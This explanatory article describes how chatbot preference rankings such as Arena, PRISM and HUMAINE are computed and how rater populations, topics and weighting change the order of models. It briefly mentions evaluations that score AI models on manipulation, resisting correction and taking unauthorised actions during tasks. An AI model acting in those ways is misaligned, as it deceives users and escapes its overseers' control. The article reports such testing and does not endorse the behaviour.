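# Do chatbot alignment rankings measure the model or the people who rate it?

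## How people's preferences become a ranking of chatbots

A preference ranking of chatbots is an ordered list of AI systems, computed from people's choices between their responses. The systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text how to reply to users. Developers cite their positions on these lists, companies use the lists to choose a product, and many readers take a high position as a sign of quality or of "alignment", a loose word for how well an AI system's behaviour fits what people want from it. The best-known list comes from Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena. On 22 November 2026, its table for text conversations covered 427 models and drew on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

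Raters are the people whose judgements are used to rank chatbots. They may be paid participants, users of a chat product or volunteers who visit a voting site, and the group they come from is called the rater population. Several studies have found that the order of the models changes with the rater population and with the subjects raters bring up, which raises the question of how much a model's position depends on the model itself. The answer depends partly on how the raters' judgements are turned into a ranking.

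### From a vote to a rating

A visitor to Arena types any question or request. The site picks two models, hides their names and shows their responses side by side. The visitor votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote them. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask for a comparison instead of a mark out of ten because it is difficult to hold a large crowd of strangers to one marking scheme, but each of them can say which of two answers is better.

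Other projects collect preferences differently. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard inside a chat application, where a user in the middle of a conversation compares the current model's next reply with a rival's. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had paid participants send the same messages to two models at once for at least three turns, then choose an overall winner and a winner on each of four narrower qualities. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had participants score up to four responses by moving a slider for each between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The researchers recorded each position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. Scores show the size of a preference as well as its direction, and researchers can always turn them into a ranking afterwards,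 but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scores are harder to compare between people.

A comparison leaves behind a short record: model A, model B, winner. Counting wins would not be enough to rank the models, because a model that had met mostly weak opponents would look strong. Arena and Scale AI both use the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength number and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two strengths:

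P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the strengths of A and B. If they are equal, the chance that A wins is one half; as a rises further above b, it approaches 1. Nobody can observe the strengths directly, so a computer searches for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Scale AI counts a tie as half a win for each side. Only differences matter in the formula, so adding 50 to every strength changes no prediction. The publisher therefore has to fix one model's score. Scale AI sets Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, at 1,000 points.

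Published scores usually follow the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. The higher-rated model's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)). In Arena's table of 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked fifth with 1,507. That 20-point gap gives Gemini an expected win rate of 52.9%, excluding ties. Against the runner-up, 7 points behind, the expected rate is 51%, so a model can rank first even if almost half of the voters would prefer its nearest rival's responses. Even a 100-point gap corresponds to a win rate of only 64%.

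Operators make some corrections before they publish ratings. Arena shows new and leading models more often than others, then reweights the votes so that how often two models are paired does not skew the scores, and it lists a model only after at least 1,000 votes (Arena, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). In May 2026 it began to count votes from a new kind of session, in which a comparison interrupts an ordinary chat. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two biases in those votes, one towards the response on the left and one towards models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each to the Bradley-Terry calculation. Scale AI makes similar adjustments for length, formatting and loading time, known as style control. With these terms included, the win rate calculated from two models' ratings is for a contest in which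 neither model has these advantages.

Models are ranked in order of their ratings. Because each rating has a margin of error, LMArena introduced a "rank spread" beside the plain rank, which gives the best and worst positions a model could hold. The best position is one plus the number of models whose whole margin lies above its own. The worst is the total number of models minus the number whose whole margin lies below its own. In one version of the table, the leader had 1,526 points, plus or minus 10, after 4,273 votes, with a spread from first to third place.

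The margin of error accounts for chance variation among the kind of votes Arena collects, but not for the possibility that other people would vote differently. The basic example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboard, reads only the two models and the winner from each vote. It does not use the voter's age or country, or the subject of the prompt.

### Reward models

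Developers use the same kind of judgement to train chatbots. They collect pairs of responses to a prompt, ask raters which they prefer, and train a second model, called a reward model, on the choices. The reward model, usually also a language model, takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number that predicts how much raters would like the response.

Reward model training also uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with the scores of two responses in place of the strengths of two chatbots. For each pair, the formula turns the difference in scores into a probability that raters would pick the response they did pick. Training adjusts the reward model to raise that probability across the whole collection of pairs. The developer can then have the chatbot write many responses, score them with the reward model and train the chatbot to write responses that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement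 learning from human feedback.

Reward modelling has far fewer comparisons per item than a leaderboard. An arena compares the same chatbots thousands of times, whereas *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that in reward modelling each response appears in only one comparison. The reward model has to generalise from the wording of the responses it has seen to responses that no one has judged. If its raters had a particular taste, the model applies that taste to the new responses too, which then shapes the chatbot itself, not only its ranking.

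### Liked, obedient or true to stated values

Kirk and colleagues define alignment as "the steering of AI behaviour towards a set of preferences or values", which leaves open whose preferences and which values. People might call a chatbot aligned because raters like its responses, because it does what its developer intended, or because it keeps to stated values such as honesty. A preference ranking measures only whether raters like the responses. A rater who likes a confident but false answer will vote for it, and that vote counts as much as any other.

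Evidence about the other senses of alignment has to come from a different kind of test. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), for instance, ran 24 models through 904 scenarios and scored their behaviour in categories such as honesty, manipulation and corrigibility (roughly, whether a system accepts correction). Arena reports that in October 2026 it launched an Alignment Index, separate from its table of preference votes, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions in sessions where models carry out tasks for users.

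### How groups of raters can differ

Two groups of people can score the same chatbots differently and still rank them in the same order. One group may be harder to please and give every response 20 points less on the slider. This lowers every model's score by the same amount, so both groups still put the same model on top.

Arena voters became harsher over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change. In all fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose, and the overall share went from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher, and newcomers started out harsher than earlier newcomers had. Yet among votes that named a winner, the share won by the stronger model showed no trend in 2024 (0.00 percentage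 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). That share had dropped in the first months of the data, when few people voted on a small set of early models, so the lack of a trend applies to the later and much larger part of the record. Stricter raters therefore do fairly little harm to a ranking. They matter more in training, where Chen and colleagues warn that a label such as "acceptable" does not mean the same thing in 2024 as it did in 2023.

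Groups may also ask about different things. In Kirk and colleagues' data, older participants talked about elections and travel more often than younger ones did. Suppose everyone prefers model A in 60% of comparisons on travel and 40% on programming. A group that writes 80% of its prompts about travel and the rest about programming will prefer A 56% of the time, while a group with the opposite habits will prefer it 44% of the time. The two groups would agree about every response if they saw the same ones, but they produce opposite rankings because they differ in topic mix, the shares of different subjects and tasks among their prompts. Arena (2026) publishes separate tables by subject for this sort of reason. The model that led the general table by 7 points led by only 1 on prompts about software and IT services, though gaps that small are well within the margins of error.

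Finally, people may read the same responses and disagree about which is better. Kirk and colleagues looked for this among people who wrote prompts with the same meaning, including seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked versions of "Does God exist?" Preferences still differed from person to person, so differences in topic probably don't explain all of the disagreement. This doesn't quite prove that people judge responses differently, because each participant had a live conversation and the models may have worded their replies differently each time. A better test would show everyone the same responses to the same prompt.

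A little algebra shows which of these differences can reach the ranking. Petrova and colleagues give each chatbot one overall skill number and add an adjustment for each group of raters. Write θ for the skill and u for the adjustment, and let c stand for the general strictness of a group, the same for all models. Then, within one group:

- strength of A = θ(A) + u(A) − c
- strength of B = θ(B) + u(B) − c
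- difference = [θ(A) − θ(B)] + [u(A) − u(B)]

A group's strictness does not affect the ranking, for the same reason that adding 50 points to every rating does not. A group difference can change the ranking only if one group favours model A over model B more than other groups do, which statisticians call a group-by-model interaction. In the results of Petrova and colleagues, Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Participants chose their own subjects, so such an interaction can come from differences in topics, in judgement or in both, and the votes alone do not show which.

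Groups of raters can differ in how strongly they prefer one chatbot to another and still rank them in the same order. If one group prefers A to B 70% of the time and another does so 60% of the time, both rank A first.

### A lead that depends on who votes

Now let group 1 prefer A to B 70% of the time and group 2 only 40% of the time. Call group 1's share of the votes s. When a leaderboard pools all the votes, the rate at which A wins is

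0.7s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.3s

This equals one half when s = 1/3. If group 1 casts less than a third of the votes, B leads; if it casts more, A leads. Neither model has changed, and no rater has changed their mind. Converted to Elo points, the results look like this:

| Group 1's share of votes | A's pooled win rate | A's lead over B in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −70 |
| 20% | 46% | −28 |
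| 33.3% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 55% | +35 |
| 100% | 70% | +147 |

Near the tipping point, raising group 1's share by ten percentage points moves the rating gap by 21 points, about the distance between first and fifth place in Arena's November table. The disagreement in the example is large, and a milder one would move the ratings less, but the leading models are so close that it could still be enough to change their order. The pooled rate also may not describe either group. At an even split, A wins 55% of the votes, although one group favours A far more heavily and the other prefers B. With three or more models, a pooled order can behave in even less obvious ways.

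*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) measures how often real groups split like this. For each pair of models on LMArena, it calculates the probability that two different groups of voters would favour opposite models, and it finds substantial variation between groups.

The share s counts votes, not people, so frequent voters have more influence. In the Arena data of Chen and colleagues, the most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of the votes on models with fixed versions. The share also depends on how a project finds its raters. An open website accepts anyone who visits, and Scale AI reports that only 7.4% of its platform's users are 55 or older. Petrova and colleagues recruited people by age, ethnicity and politics, then weighted the groups to match the census, which gives an older person's preference much more influence on the final ranking.

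## Participants from 75 countries choosing their own topics: the PRISM study

In a 2024 study, Kirk and colleagues asked how far a chatbot ranking depends on its raters. Earlier collections of human feedback recorded little about the people who gave it, and some relied on very few raters. In one widely used dataset, 28 raters, all living in the United States, supplied more than 80% of the feedback. Kirk and colleagues' dataset, PRISM, links every score to a profile of the person who gave it, so anyone can recompute the ranking for one group of raters or one kind of conversation.

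The 21 models in PRISM, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, date from late 2023. Developers have since replaced them, so their ranking doesn't show how today's chatbots compare. The study is still useful because it shows how much the ranking changed when the raters or the topics changed.

### Who took part and what they did

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the United States and Britain, they aimed for samples that matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. They ran 31 smaller studies in other countries, with quotas to keep the countries with the most Prolific workers from dominating. The participants came from 75 countries of birth, but 42% were born in the US or Britain, 65% were white, and nearly all wrote in English. Even after the researchers reduced the overrepresented groups, leaving 243 participants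 in the British sample and 230 in the American one, some groups' shares differed from the census by up to about 7 percentage points. The British sample had too few people over 65, and the American sample had too many white participants.

Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a language model. They mostly agreed that responses should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They agreed much less about whether a model should reflect their own values. Those ratings averaged 54 and were spread widely on both sides.

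Then 1,396 of them went on to talk to the models, in 8,011 conversations between 22 November and 22 December 2023. The researchers asked each person for six conversations, two of each type:

- unguided, on any subject at all
- values guided, on something important to the participant, such as work, religion or family
- controversy guided, on something people in the participant's community or country would disagree about

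Up to four randomly chosen models answered the opening prompt, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100 on the slider. The researchers instructed the models to limit their answers to 50 words, so that length would not sway the scores, but the models often exceeded the limit and averaged 89 words. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model. Kirk and colleagues point out that this may have distorted some scores, because a participant could have favoured an offensive or provocative model just to have a more interesting conversation.

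### Who raises which subjects

To compare what participants talked about, the researchers used a language model to turn each opening prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then grouped prompts with similar numbers. About 70% of the prompts fell into 22 topics, from managing relationships to the weather. For each topic, the researchers estimated how much a participant's gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth, as well as the type of conversation, raised or lowered the chance of the participant bringing it up.

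The type of conversation strongly affected which topics participants discussed. Abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict came up more in the controversy conversations, relationships and religion in the values conversations, and recipes and travel in the unguided ones. Climate change was the only topic not significantly linked to conversation type.

Participants' identities also had some effect on which topics they raised. After controlling for conversation type, 11% of the estimated links between identity and topic were significant at a level that only about 1% would reach by chance. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, Black participants raised climate change less often than white participants, and people born in the US asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

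These differences in topic mix were tendencies, and every topic had prompts from many kinds of people. The researchers also looked for much tighter clusters, in which different people had asked almost the same thing. They found 273, and 84% were at least as mixed in gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region as a random group of participants of the same size. The exceptions were mostly about local subjects. White Americans wrote most of the largest cluster on gun laws, and white British participants wrote the clusters on Scottish independence and Brexit.

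Fourteen participants asked "Does God exist?", one of the shared prompts. They came from every region in the study and from four ethnic groups, and half were religious. They are too few to show whether believers as a group want a different answer from non-believers. But three of them received exactly the same reply, the single word "yes" from flan-t5-xxl, one of the weaker models, and gave it 71, 17 and 17 points.

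Kirk and colleagues found 40 cases like this, in which at least two people rated the same reply to the same prompt. The highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. Some of that gap could come from imprecise use of the slider. The researchers could check this because 44 times a single participant received the same reply from two or more models. In those cases the average gap was 5.8 points and the median was 1, far smaller than the gap between people.

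Many of the 40 cases were greetings, though, and people could have scored the same reply differently just because some were stricter than others. A disagreement that matters for a ranking would show up only if people scored the same two replies and put them in opposite orders.

### Turning the scores into a ranking

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by the scores for the opening responses. They included only the 1,246 participants who had completed conversations of every type, and kept equal numbers of each type per person, which left 6,669 conversations. Four responses to one prompt make six pairs, and the higher-scoring response in each pair wins. If the scores are within 5 points, the pair counts as a tie and each response gets one win.

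The PRISM study turned these wins into a ranking using Pairwise Rank Centrality, which Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012) introduced in *Rank Centrality*. The method is related to PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, and can be explained as a walker moving between models. At each step, one of the other models is picked at random as a challenger. The walker moves to the challenger with a probability equal to the challenger's win rate against the current model, and otherwise stays put. Each model's score is the share of time the walker spends on it over a very large number of steps.

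Suppose there are three models. A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 75%, and B beats C in two thirds. A walker on A has a one-half chance of drawing B as the challenger, and B beats A 40% of the time, so the chance of moving from A to B is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. The other chances follow in the same way:

| Walker stands on | Moves to A | Moves to B | Moves to C | Stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 20% | 12.5% | 67.5% |
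| B | 30% | – | 16.7% | 53.3% |
| C | 37.5% | 33.3% | – | 29.2% |

In the long run the walker spends 1/2 of the time on A, 1/3 on B and 1/6 on C. These shares hold steady because the walker moves equally often in both directions. Out of 600 steps, the walker begins 300 on A, and 20% of those, or 60, lead to B. It begins 200 on B, and 30% of those, also 60, lead back to A.

Beating a strong model raises a model's score more than beating a weak one, because the walker spends more time on the strong model and so has more chances to move from it to the winner. If C's win rate against A rose by 25 percentage points, to 50%, its score would rise from 17% to 26%. The same improvement against B would raise it only to 24%.

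The win rates in this example fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with strengths in the ratio 3:2:1, and the walk recovers that ratio. *Rank Centrality* reports that the two methods perform equally well when the comparisons come from such a model. Kirk and colleagues preferred the walk to the running Elo scores used in chess because its result doesn't depend on the order of the comparisons and its scores can be compared between groups.

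The PRISM study also tested how much its ranking depended on choices made in the analysis. Other methods, including average scores and average win rates, gave rankings that correlated with the original at 0.8 to 1.0, where 1.0 means the same order. The models at the top and bottom stayed there, while those in the middle changed places. The same happened when the study changed the size of the gap that counts as a tie. Adjusting for how harshly each participant scored made practically no difference to the order.

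### Changes with the subject

Command, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, came first in Kirk and colleagues' overall ranking, followed by Google's palm-2. GPT-4 was only ninth. The researchers also ranked the models separately for each of the three types of conversation. Command stayed first in all three, but zephyr-7b, a small open model that was fourth overall, ranged from second to ninth. It did well on controversial subjects and poorly in unguided conversations. Anthropic's claude-2 had the opposite pattern and ranged from sixth to thirteenth.

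These changes have the best support of any in the study. The same 1,246 people supplied all three rankings, with equal numbers of conversations in each, so a difference between groups of raters cannot explain the changes. Each ranking draws on about 2,200 conversations, or roughly 56 comparisons for each pair of models. Participants may have judged by different standards when discussing a controversy than when asking for a recipe, or some models may have handled one kind of subject better than the other. Either way, someone building a leaderboard from these models could move zephyr-7b or claude-2 several places by changing the instructions to participants.

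### Changes with the place

The researchers also ranked the models separately for participants born in each of seven regions. The three changes they highlight are based on very different amounts of data. The last two columns below are estimates, which assume that each region kept the same share of its participants as the full sample did when the researchers balanced the conversation types.

| Model | Region of birth | Overall rank | Rank in region | Participants in ranking | Comparisons per pair of models |
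|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| palm-2 | United States | 2 | 6 | about 280 | about 38 |
| mistral-7b | Africa | 14 | 7 | about 100 | about 13 |
| llama-7b | Asia | 7 | 14 | about 50 | about 7 |

With seven comparisons for a pair, a single changed result moves the win rate by 14 percentage points. The walk helps by combining information from all the pairs, but Kirk and colleagues show that it doesn't help enough. They drew 100 participants at random a thousand times and ranked the models for each draw. Although these groups differed only by chance, the scores of the top ten models overlapped so much that no clear order remained. The African group has about 100 participants, and the Asian group has about half as many.

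A ranking can meet the data requirement in *Rank Centrality* and still depend heavily on who is in the sample. The requirement is on the order of n log n comparisons for n models, or about 64 for 21 models. Ten PRISM participants supply about 283 comparisons, yet Kirk and colleagues found that almost any model could come out near the top in a sample of that size.

The three changes in the table also call for caution because they are among the larger of 147 possible changes of rank (21 models in seven regions). With that many, some large changes would appear even if people everywhere had the same preferences. The researchers give no margin of error for the individual changes. Of the three, palm-2's fall in the US is the most credible, while llama-7b's fall in Asia could easily be chance.

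The regional groups are also narrower than their labels suggest. Of the 118 participants born in Africa, 91 were born in South Africa. Sixty were born in Asia outside the Middle East, but only 18 participants said they lived there, all in Japan or South Korea, so most of the "Asian" raters must have lived outside the region.

Even a reliable difference between regions could come from the topics people chose. Everyone contributed equal numbers of unguided, values and controversy conversations, but for the controversy conversations Americans might have chosen abortion while Britons chose Brexit. The researchers tried comparing men's and women's scores for the same model on the same topic, but many of those combinations contained only a few people.

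The bottom of the table was far more stable. The three lowest models overall, flan-t5-xxl and two versions of luminous, were also the three lowest in every region. Raters of all kinds could tell these models from the rest, whatever topics they chose.

### A different order from Chatbot Arena

Kirk and colleagues compared their results with votes from Chatbot Arena, which included 14 of the same models. To make the two datasets comparable, they drew 80 comparisons for each pair of models from each source, applied the same ranking method to both, and repeated this a thousand times. The GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, and open models such as zephyr-7b and pythia-12b did significantly better.

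The rater population is only one possible reason for the difference. Arena's users often asked for help with tasks such as programming, whereas PRISM asked participants to discuss values or controversial topics in two thirds of the conversations. PRISM paid its participants, while Arena's voters were volunteers. PRISM also instructed its models to be brief. The votes came from different periods because the researchers judged the 9,804 Arena votes from the weeks of their own study too few for a fair comparison. The contrast therefore shows that two sincere attempts to collect preferences can produce different leaderboards, but it does not show which difference was responsible.

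For clues, the researchers read through comparisons between command and the GPT-4 models and noted what seemed to please or annoy participants. They then tested these features on 30,049 opening responses with a regression, which estimates how many points each feature adds or subtracts when the others stay the same:

| Feature of the response | Estimated effect on score |
|---|---|
| 100 more characters | +2.7 |
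| Numbered or bulleted list | +7.2 |
| Ends with a question | +2.6 |
| Contains line breaks | −10.8 |
| Refuses to engage | −9.0 |
| Names itself or its developer | −3.6 |
| States that it is an AI without opinions | −2.3 |

Some of these features occur together, so their effects combine. A list contains line breaks, so its net effect is −3.6 points, which about 130 extra characters would offset. Refusals often include a reminder that the speaker is an AI, and those that do lose more than 11 points.

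The regression is better evidence that participants disliked refusals than how often they chose a model that had not refused. At least one model refused in about 9% of conversations, and in 73% of those the participant chose a model that had not. But if one model out of four refuses, a participant picking at random will choose one that didn't 75% of the time.

Together, the features account for only about 6% of the variation in scores (an R-squared of 0.06), but they can still affect the ranking. Many other influences on individual scores average out over hundreds of responses, whereas each refusal lowers a model's average. If one model's refusal rate were 20 percentage points higher than another's, the estimate implies that its average score would be 1.8 points lower, which could matter among closely matched models. This estimate is rough because models refuse more often on some subjects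 than on others, and the regression does not separate the effect of a refusal from the effects of the subject, the participant or the model.

### Who chooses the model and who has to use it

In the last part of the study, Kirk and colleagues asked what happens when one group's preferences decide which model everybody uses. They let each group choose one of the 21 existing models, though ideally they would have trained a new model on each group's feedback.

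The simulation first draws a group to put "in the seat of power". Four versions draw 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the whole national sample. Three others draw 100 people who are all men, all white or all at least 45 years old. The simulation selects the model with the highest average score from the group, then checks how the people affected by that choice had scored the same model. The researchers did this for the whole sample and separately for participants who were not men, not white or under 45, and repeated the draw many times.

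Because the result varies from draw to draw, the PRISM study compared whole distributions of outcomes. One way of choosing the group beats another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of satisfaction, which economists call first-order stochastic dominance. By this standard, larger groups beat smaller ones because they were less likely to choose a poor model by chance. Groups drawn from everyone also beat all-male groups at choosing models that satisfied the American population as a whole.

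Groups of white participants gave a less expected result. For the whole American sample, 100 white people seemed to choose better than 100 people drawn from everyone, but non-white participants were worse off under their choices. These two findings are compatible. Suppose that 70% of a population is white, and that the average scores for two models are as follows:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
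| White participants | 74 | 68 |
| Non-white participants | 60 | 70 |
| Whole population | 69.8 | 68.6 |

X is slightly better for the population on average. White participants prefer it by 6 points, while in a mixed group it leads by only 1.2. If chance typically shifts the margin in a group of 100 by 3 points in either direction, white groups choose X about 98% of the time and mixed groups about 66%. White groups choose it more reliably because they leave out the people who dislike it. At these rates, the population averages 69.8 points when white groups choose and 69.4 when mixed groups do, while non-white participants average 60.2 and 63.4 respectively.

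It is uncertain whether this happened in PRISM, but the American sample overrepresented white people, which would make their favourite model look better for everyone than it was. The researchers also warn that samples this small may differ from the population in ways they did not measure, and that the groups may have preferred different models because they talked about different things. The results were similar for Britain, and also when the researchers filled in estimates for models that a participant had never seen.

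The researchers also counted how often participants chose each model when it was offered. In the American sample, participants chose the most popular model 45% of the time. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that no single model will satisfy everyone, since participants chose a different one more than half the time, and the figure could only have been lower if all 20 other models had been offered at once.

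The 45% is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it may appear. A participant usually had four responses to choose from, so picking at random would give each model 25%. If the three rivals were equally strong and choices followed the same logic as the Bradley-Terry formula, a model chosen 45% of the time would beat any one rival in about 71% of direct comparisons. The figure is also an average over conversations, so it doesn't show whether participants have fixed favourites. Perhaps 45% of them always prefer the leading model and the others never do, in which case a single model would leave most people permanently dissatisfied. But every participant might instead prefer it in 45% of their conversations, and then offering different models to different groups would not help.

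## Census-weighted panels in the US and UK: the HUMAINE study

PRISM's regional groups were too small to show reliably whether people born in different places prefer different chatbots. HUMAINE, the project behind the rankings of Petrova and colleagues, has much larger groups because the researchers set a recruitment target for each one. It covers only the United States and Britain and groups people by age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

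All three researchers work for Prolific, which PRISM also used to recruit its participants. Prolific sells AI developers and researchers access to study participants, so it stands to gain if these customers conclude that volunteers on public voting sites are the wrong raters. Outsiders can partly check the ranking because Petrova and colleagues have released the participants' votes.

### Recruiting for 22 groups

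The study's 23,404 participants belonged to 22 overlapping groups, or strata, split between the US and the UK: six by age, eight by ethnicity and eight by politics. A 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat, for example, belonged to three. Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), the post that launched the project, gives a target of about 1,000 people per group.

Participants could talk about anything relevant to their work, studies, hobbies or daily life. The median conversation lasted six turns, twice the required minimum. Both chatbots received the same messages, so neither got an easier conversation, although a follow-up question could still suit one chatbot's last reply better than the other's.

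A program chose which two of the 28 chatbots to compare. It favoured contests predicted to be close, since a lopsided one adds little information. Successful chatbots therefore met stronger opponents.

After the conversation, participants answered five questions, each time picking one chatbot or a tie:

- task performance and reasoning
- communication style
- how smoothly the chatbot handled the conversation
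- trust, ethics and safety
- the overall winner

The first four came out of a pilot study in which 514 Americans rated chatbots on 30 qualities. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers merged them. Even so, Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a report on the project up to June 2026, found that a single factor accounts for 65% of the variation in the five remaining answers. Participants seem to form one general impression that influences their other answers, so a chatbot's first places on all five questions are not independent results.

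### One comparison, step by step

HUMAINE's statistical model extends Bradley-Terry in two ways, by allowing for ties and for differences between groups. For any one rater, the calculation adds up a chatbot's adjustments, u, for that person's age, ethnicity and politics, and combines the total with the chatbot's baseline skill, θ. The advantage of chatbot A over chatbot B, written η, is then

η = [θ(A) − θ(B)] + [sum of u for A − sum of u for B] / √3

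Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three characteristics on the same scale as the effect of one. The advantage determines the chances of the three possible outcomes:

- A wins: e^η / Z
- tie: ν / Z
- B wins: e^(−η) / Z

Z is the sum of the three numerators, so the chances add up to 1. The number ν sets how common ties are, and each of the five questions has its own value. Without ties, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, except that the difference in skill is doubled.

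Suppose the calculation has produced these values, which are invented:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline skill | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Aged 18–34 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Aged 35–54 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Aged 55 and over | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| Hispanic | +0.04 | 0 |
| Democrat | −0.01 | +0.02 |

For a young Hispanic Democrat, A's adjustments add up to 0.18 and B's to −0.03, a difference of 0.21. Dividing by √3 gives 0.12. B's baseline skill is 0.03 higher, which reduces A's advantage to 0.09. If ν is 0.25, A wins 49% of the time, B wins 40% and the remaining 11% are ties.

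A Hispanic Democrat aged 60 has the same ethnic and political adjustments but a different age adjustment. A's adjustments now sum to −0.12 and B's to 0.12, which makes A's advantage −0.17. A wins 37% of the time and B wins 52%, so the two raters favour different chatbots even though they differ only in age.

Estimating all the adjustments together lets the study separate the effect of age from those of ethnicity and politics. Older people in both countries are more likely than younger ones to be white and to support conservative parties, so if the study had only compared the votes of each age group, some of the apparent effect of age could have come from ethnicity or politics. The study can separate these effects because it also has votes from young conservatives and older people from ethnic minorities.

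### Guarding against chance in small groups

If a few dozen older participants happened to dislike a chatbot, a calculation using only their data would give it a large negative adjustment. HUMAINE reduces this risk through partial pooling, which pulls each group's result towards the overall result, more strongly when the group has little data.

A simplified version shows how this works. Say that one group's votes, taken alone, suggest an adjustment of +0.30, and that adjustments for that characteristic typically have a size of about 0.10, a quantity called τ. If the standard error of the group's result is s, the calculation keeps this fraction of it:

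τ² / (τ² + s²)

With a standard error of 0.10, the calculation keeps half of the raw estimate, so the adjustment becomes +0.15. With a quarter as many votes, the standard error doubles to 0.20, the calculation keeps only a fifth, and the adjustment falls to +0.06.

The researchers start by assuming that τ is small, about 0.08 on average, and then use the votes to adjust it separately for age, ethnicity and politics. If age groups differ strongly and consistently, τ for age grows and the calculation shrinks the age adjustments less. The adjustments for political groups shrink towards zero if those groups hardly differ.

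### Weighting the groups to match the population

HUMAINE recruited roughly equal numbers of participants from groups of very different sizes. This provides enough data on the smaller groups but overrepresents them in a simple total. Post-stratification corrects this by weighting each group's adjustment by its share of the population.

In the example, A's age adjustment minus B's is +0.20 for the youngest group, +0.05 for the middle group and −0.25 for the oldest. Assume that the ethnic and political adjustments cancel out across the population. The following table converts A's resulting lead into Elo points, leaving out ties:

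| Ages 18–34, 35–54, 55+ | A's lead over B in points |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | −10 |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | −15 |
| 60%, 33%, 7% | +13 |

B leads if the weights are similar to those of an ageing country, and A leads on a website with few older users.

The table also shows that weighting by age changes little when each age group is already close to a third of the population. Weighting by ethnicity can matter more. White people are one of four ethnic groups in each country's sample but a majority of its population, so weighting gives their preferences much more influence.

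In a summary of the study, Petrova and colleagues write that the leaderboard "reflects the population rather than the sample", but this is true only for the characteristics used in the weighting. Weighting can correct the share of people over 55, but not for differences between those who sign up for paid online studies and others their age. Those who sign up may well be more comfortable with technology. The weights also don't account for gender, education or income. Neither country's census records which party people support, so the political weights must come from another source.

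### A clear winner and a changeable middle

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 chatbots. Petrova and colleagues calculated that figure by drawing many sets of skills and adjustments that were plausible given the votes, ranking the chatbots for each set and counting how often Gemini came first. DeepSeek V3 was second. Magistral Medium, Grok 4 and Grok 3 followed closely, with overlapping margins of error, and many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable.

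The researchers then compared each chatbot's rank within a group to its overall rank. The average difference, in either direction, was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Magistral, the favourite of young Americans, ranked four places lower in the oldest group than in the youngest in the US, and eight places lower in Britain. Gemini ranked higher among older participants, who placed it first in both countries.

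Age therefore stands out, but the order of ethnicity and politics is less certain. The launch post, based on 21,352 sets of answers about 27 chatbots, described disagreement between ethnic groups as moderate and between political groups as low. The later paper found slightly more movement by politics than by ethnicity.

Gemini could be a strong overall leader despite this much movement because the 95.6% refers to a weighted average over everyone, and its lead was large enough to outweigh its weaker results among young Americans. Further down, where neighbouring chatbots were nearly tied, a small difference in taste could move one of them several places. Prolific concluded at the launch that group differences "were not large enough to fundamentally alter the top-level rankings". Someone who wants the single most popular chatbot could therefore largely ignore them, but they matter to a company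 choosing between the third and the eighth for older customers. Some of the movement is also due to chance, since each group supplied only 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons to cover all 28 chatbots.

The rankings changed with the question too. Grok 3 ranked second for task performance but eighth for communication style. Magistral ranked second for the flow of the conversation, seventh for task performance and twelfth for trust, ethics and safety. The paper's results place Gemini first on every question, but its discussion contradicts this by saying that DeepSeek V3 led on communication style.

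### When participants could not choose

Participants called a tie in 65% of their answers about trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% of those about the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may be similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations give people little to judge safety by. The second explanation is plausible when someone asks for a recipe or a football result. Because of the ties, the ranking on trust draws most of its information from about a third of the comparisons.

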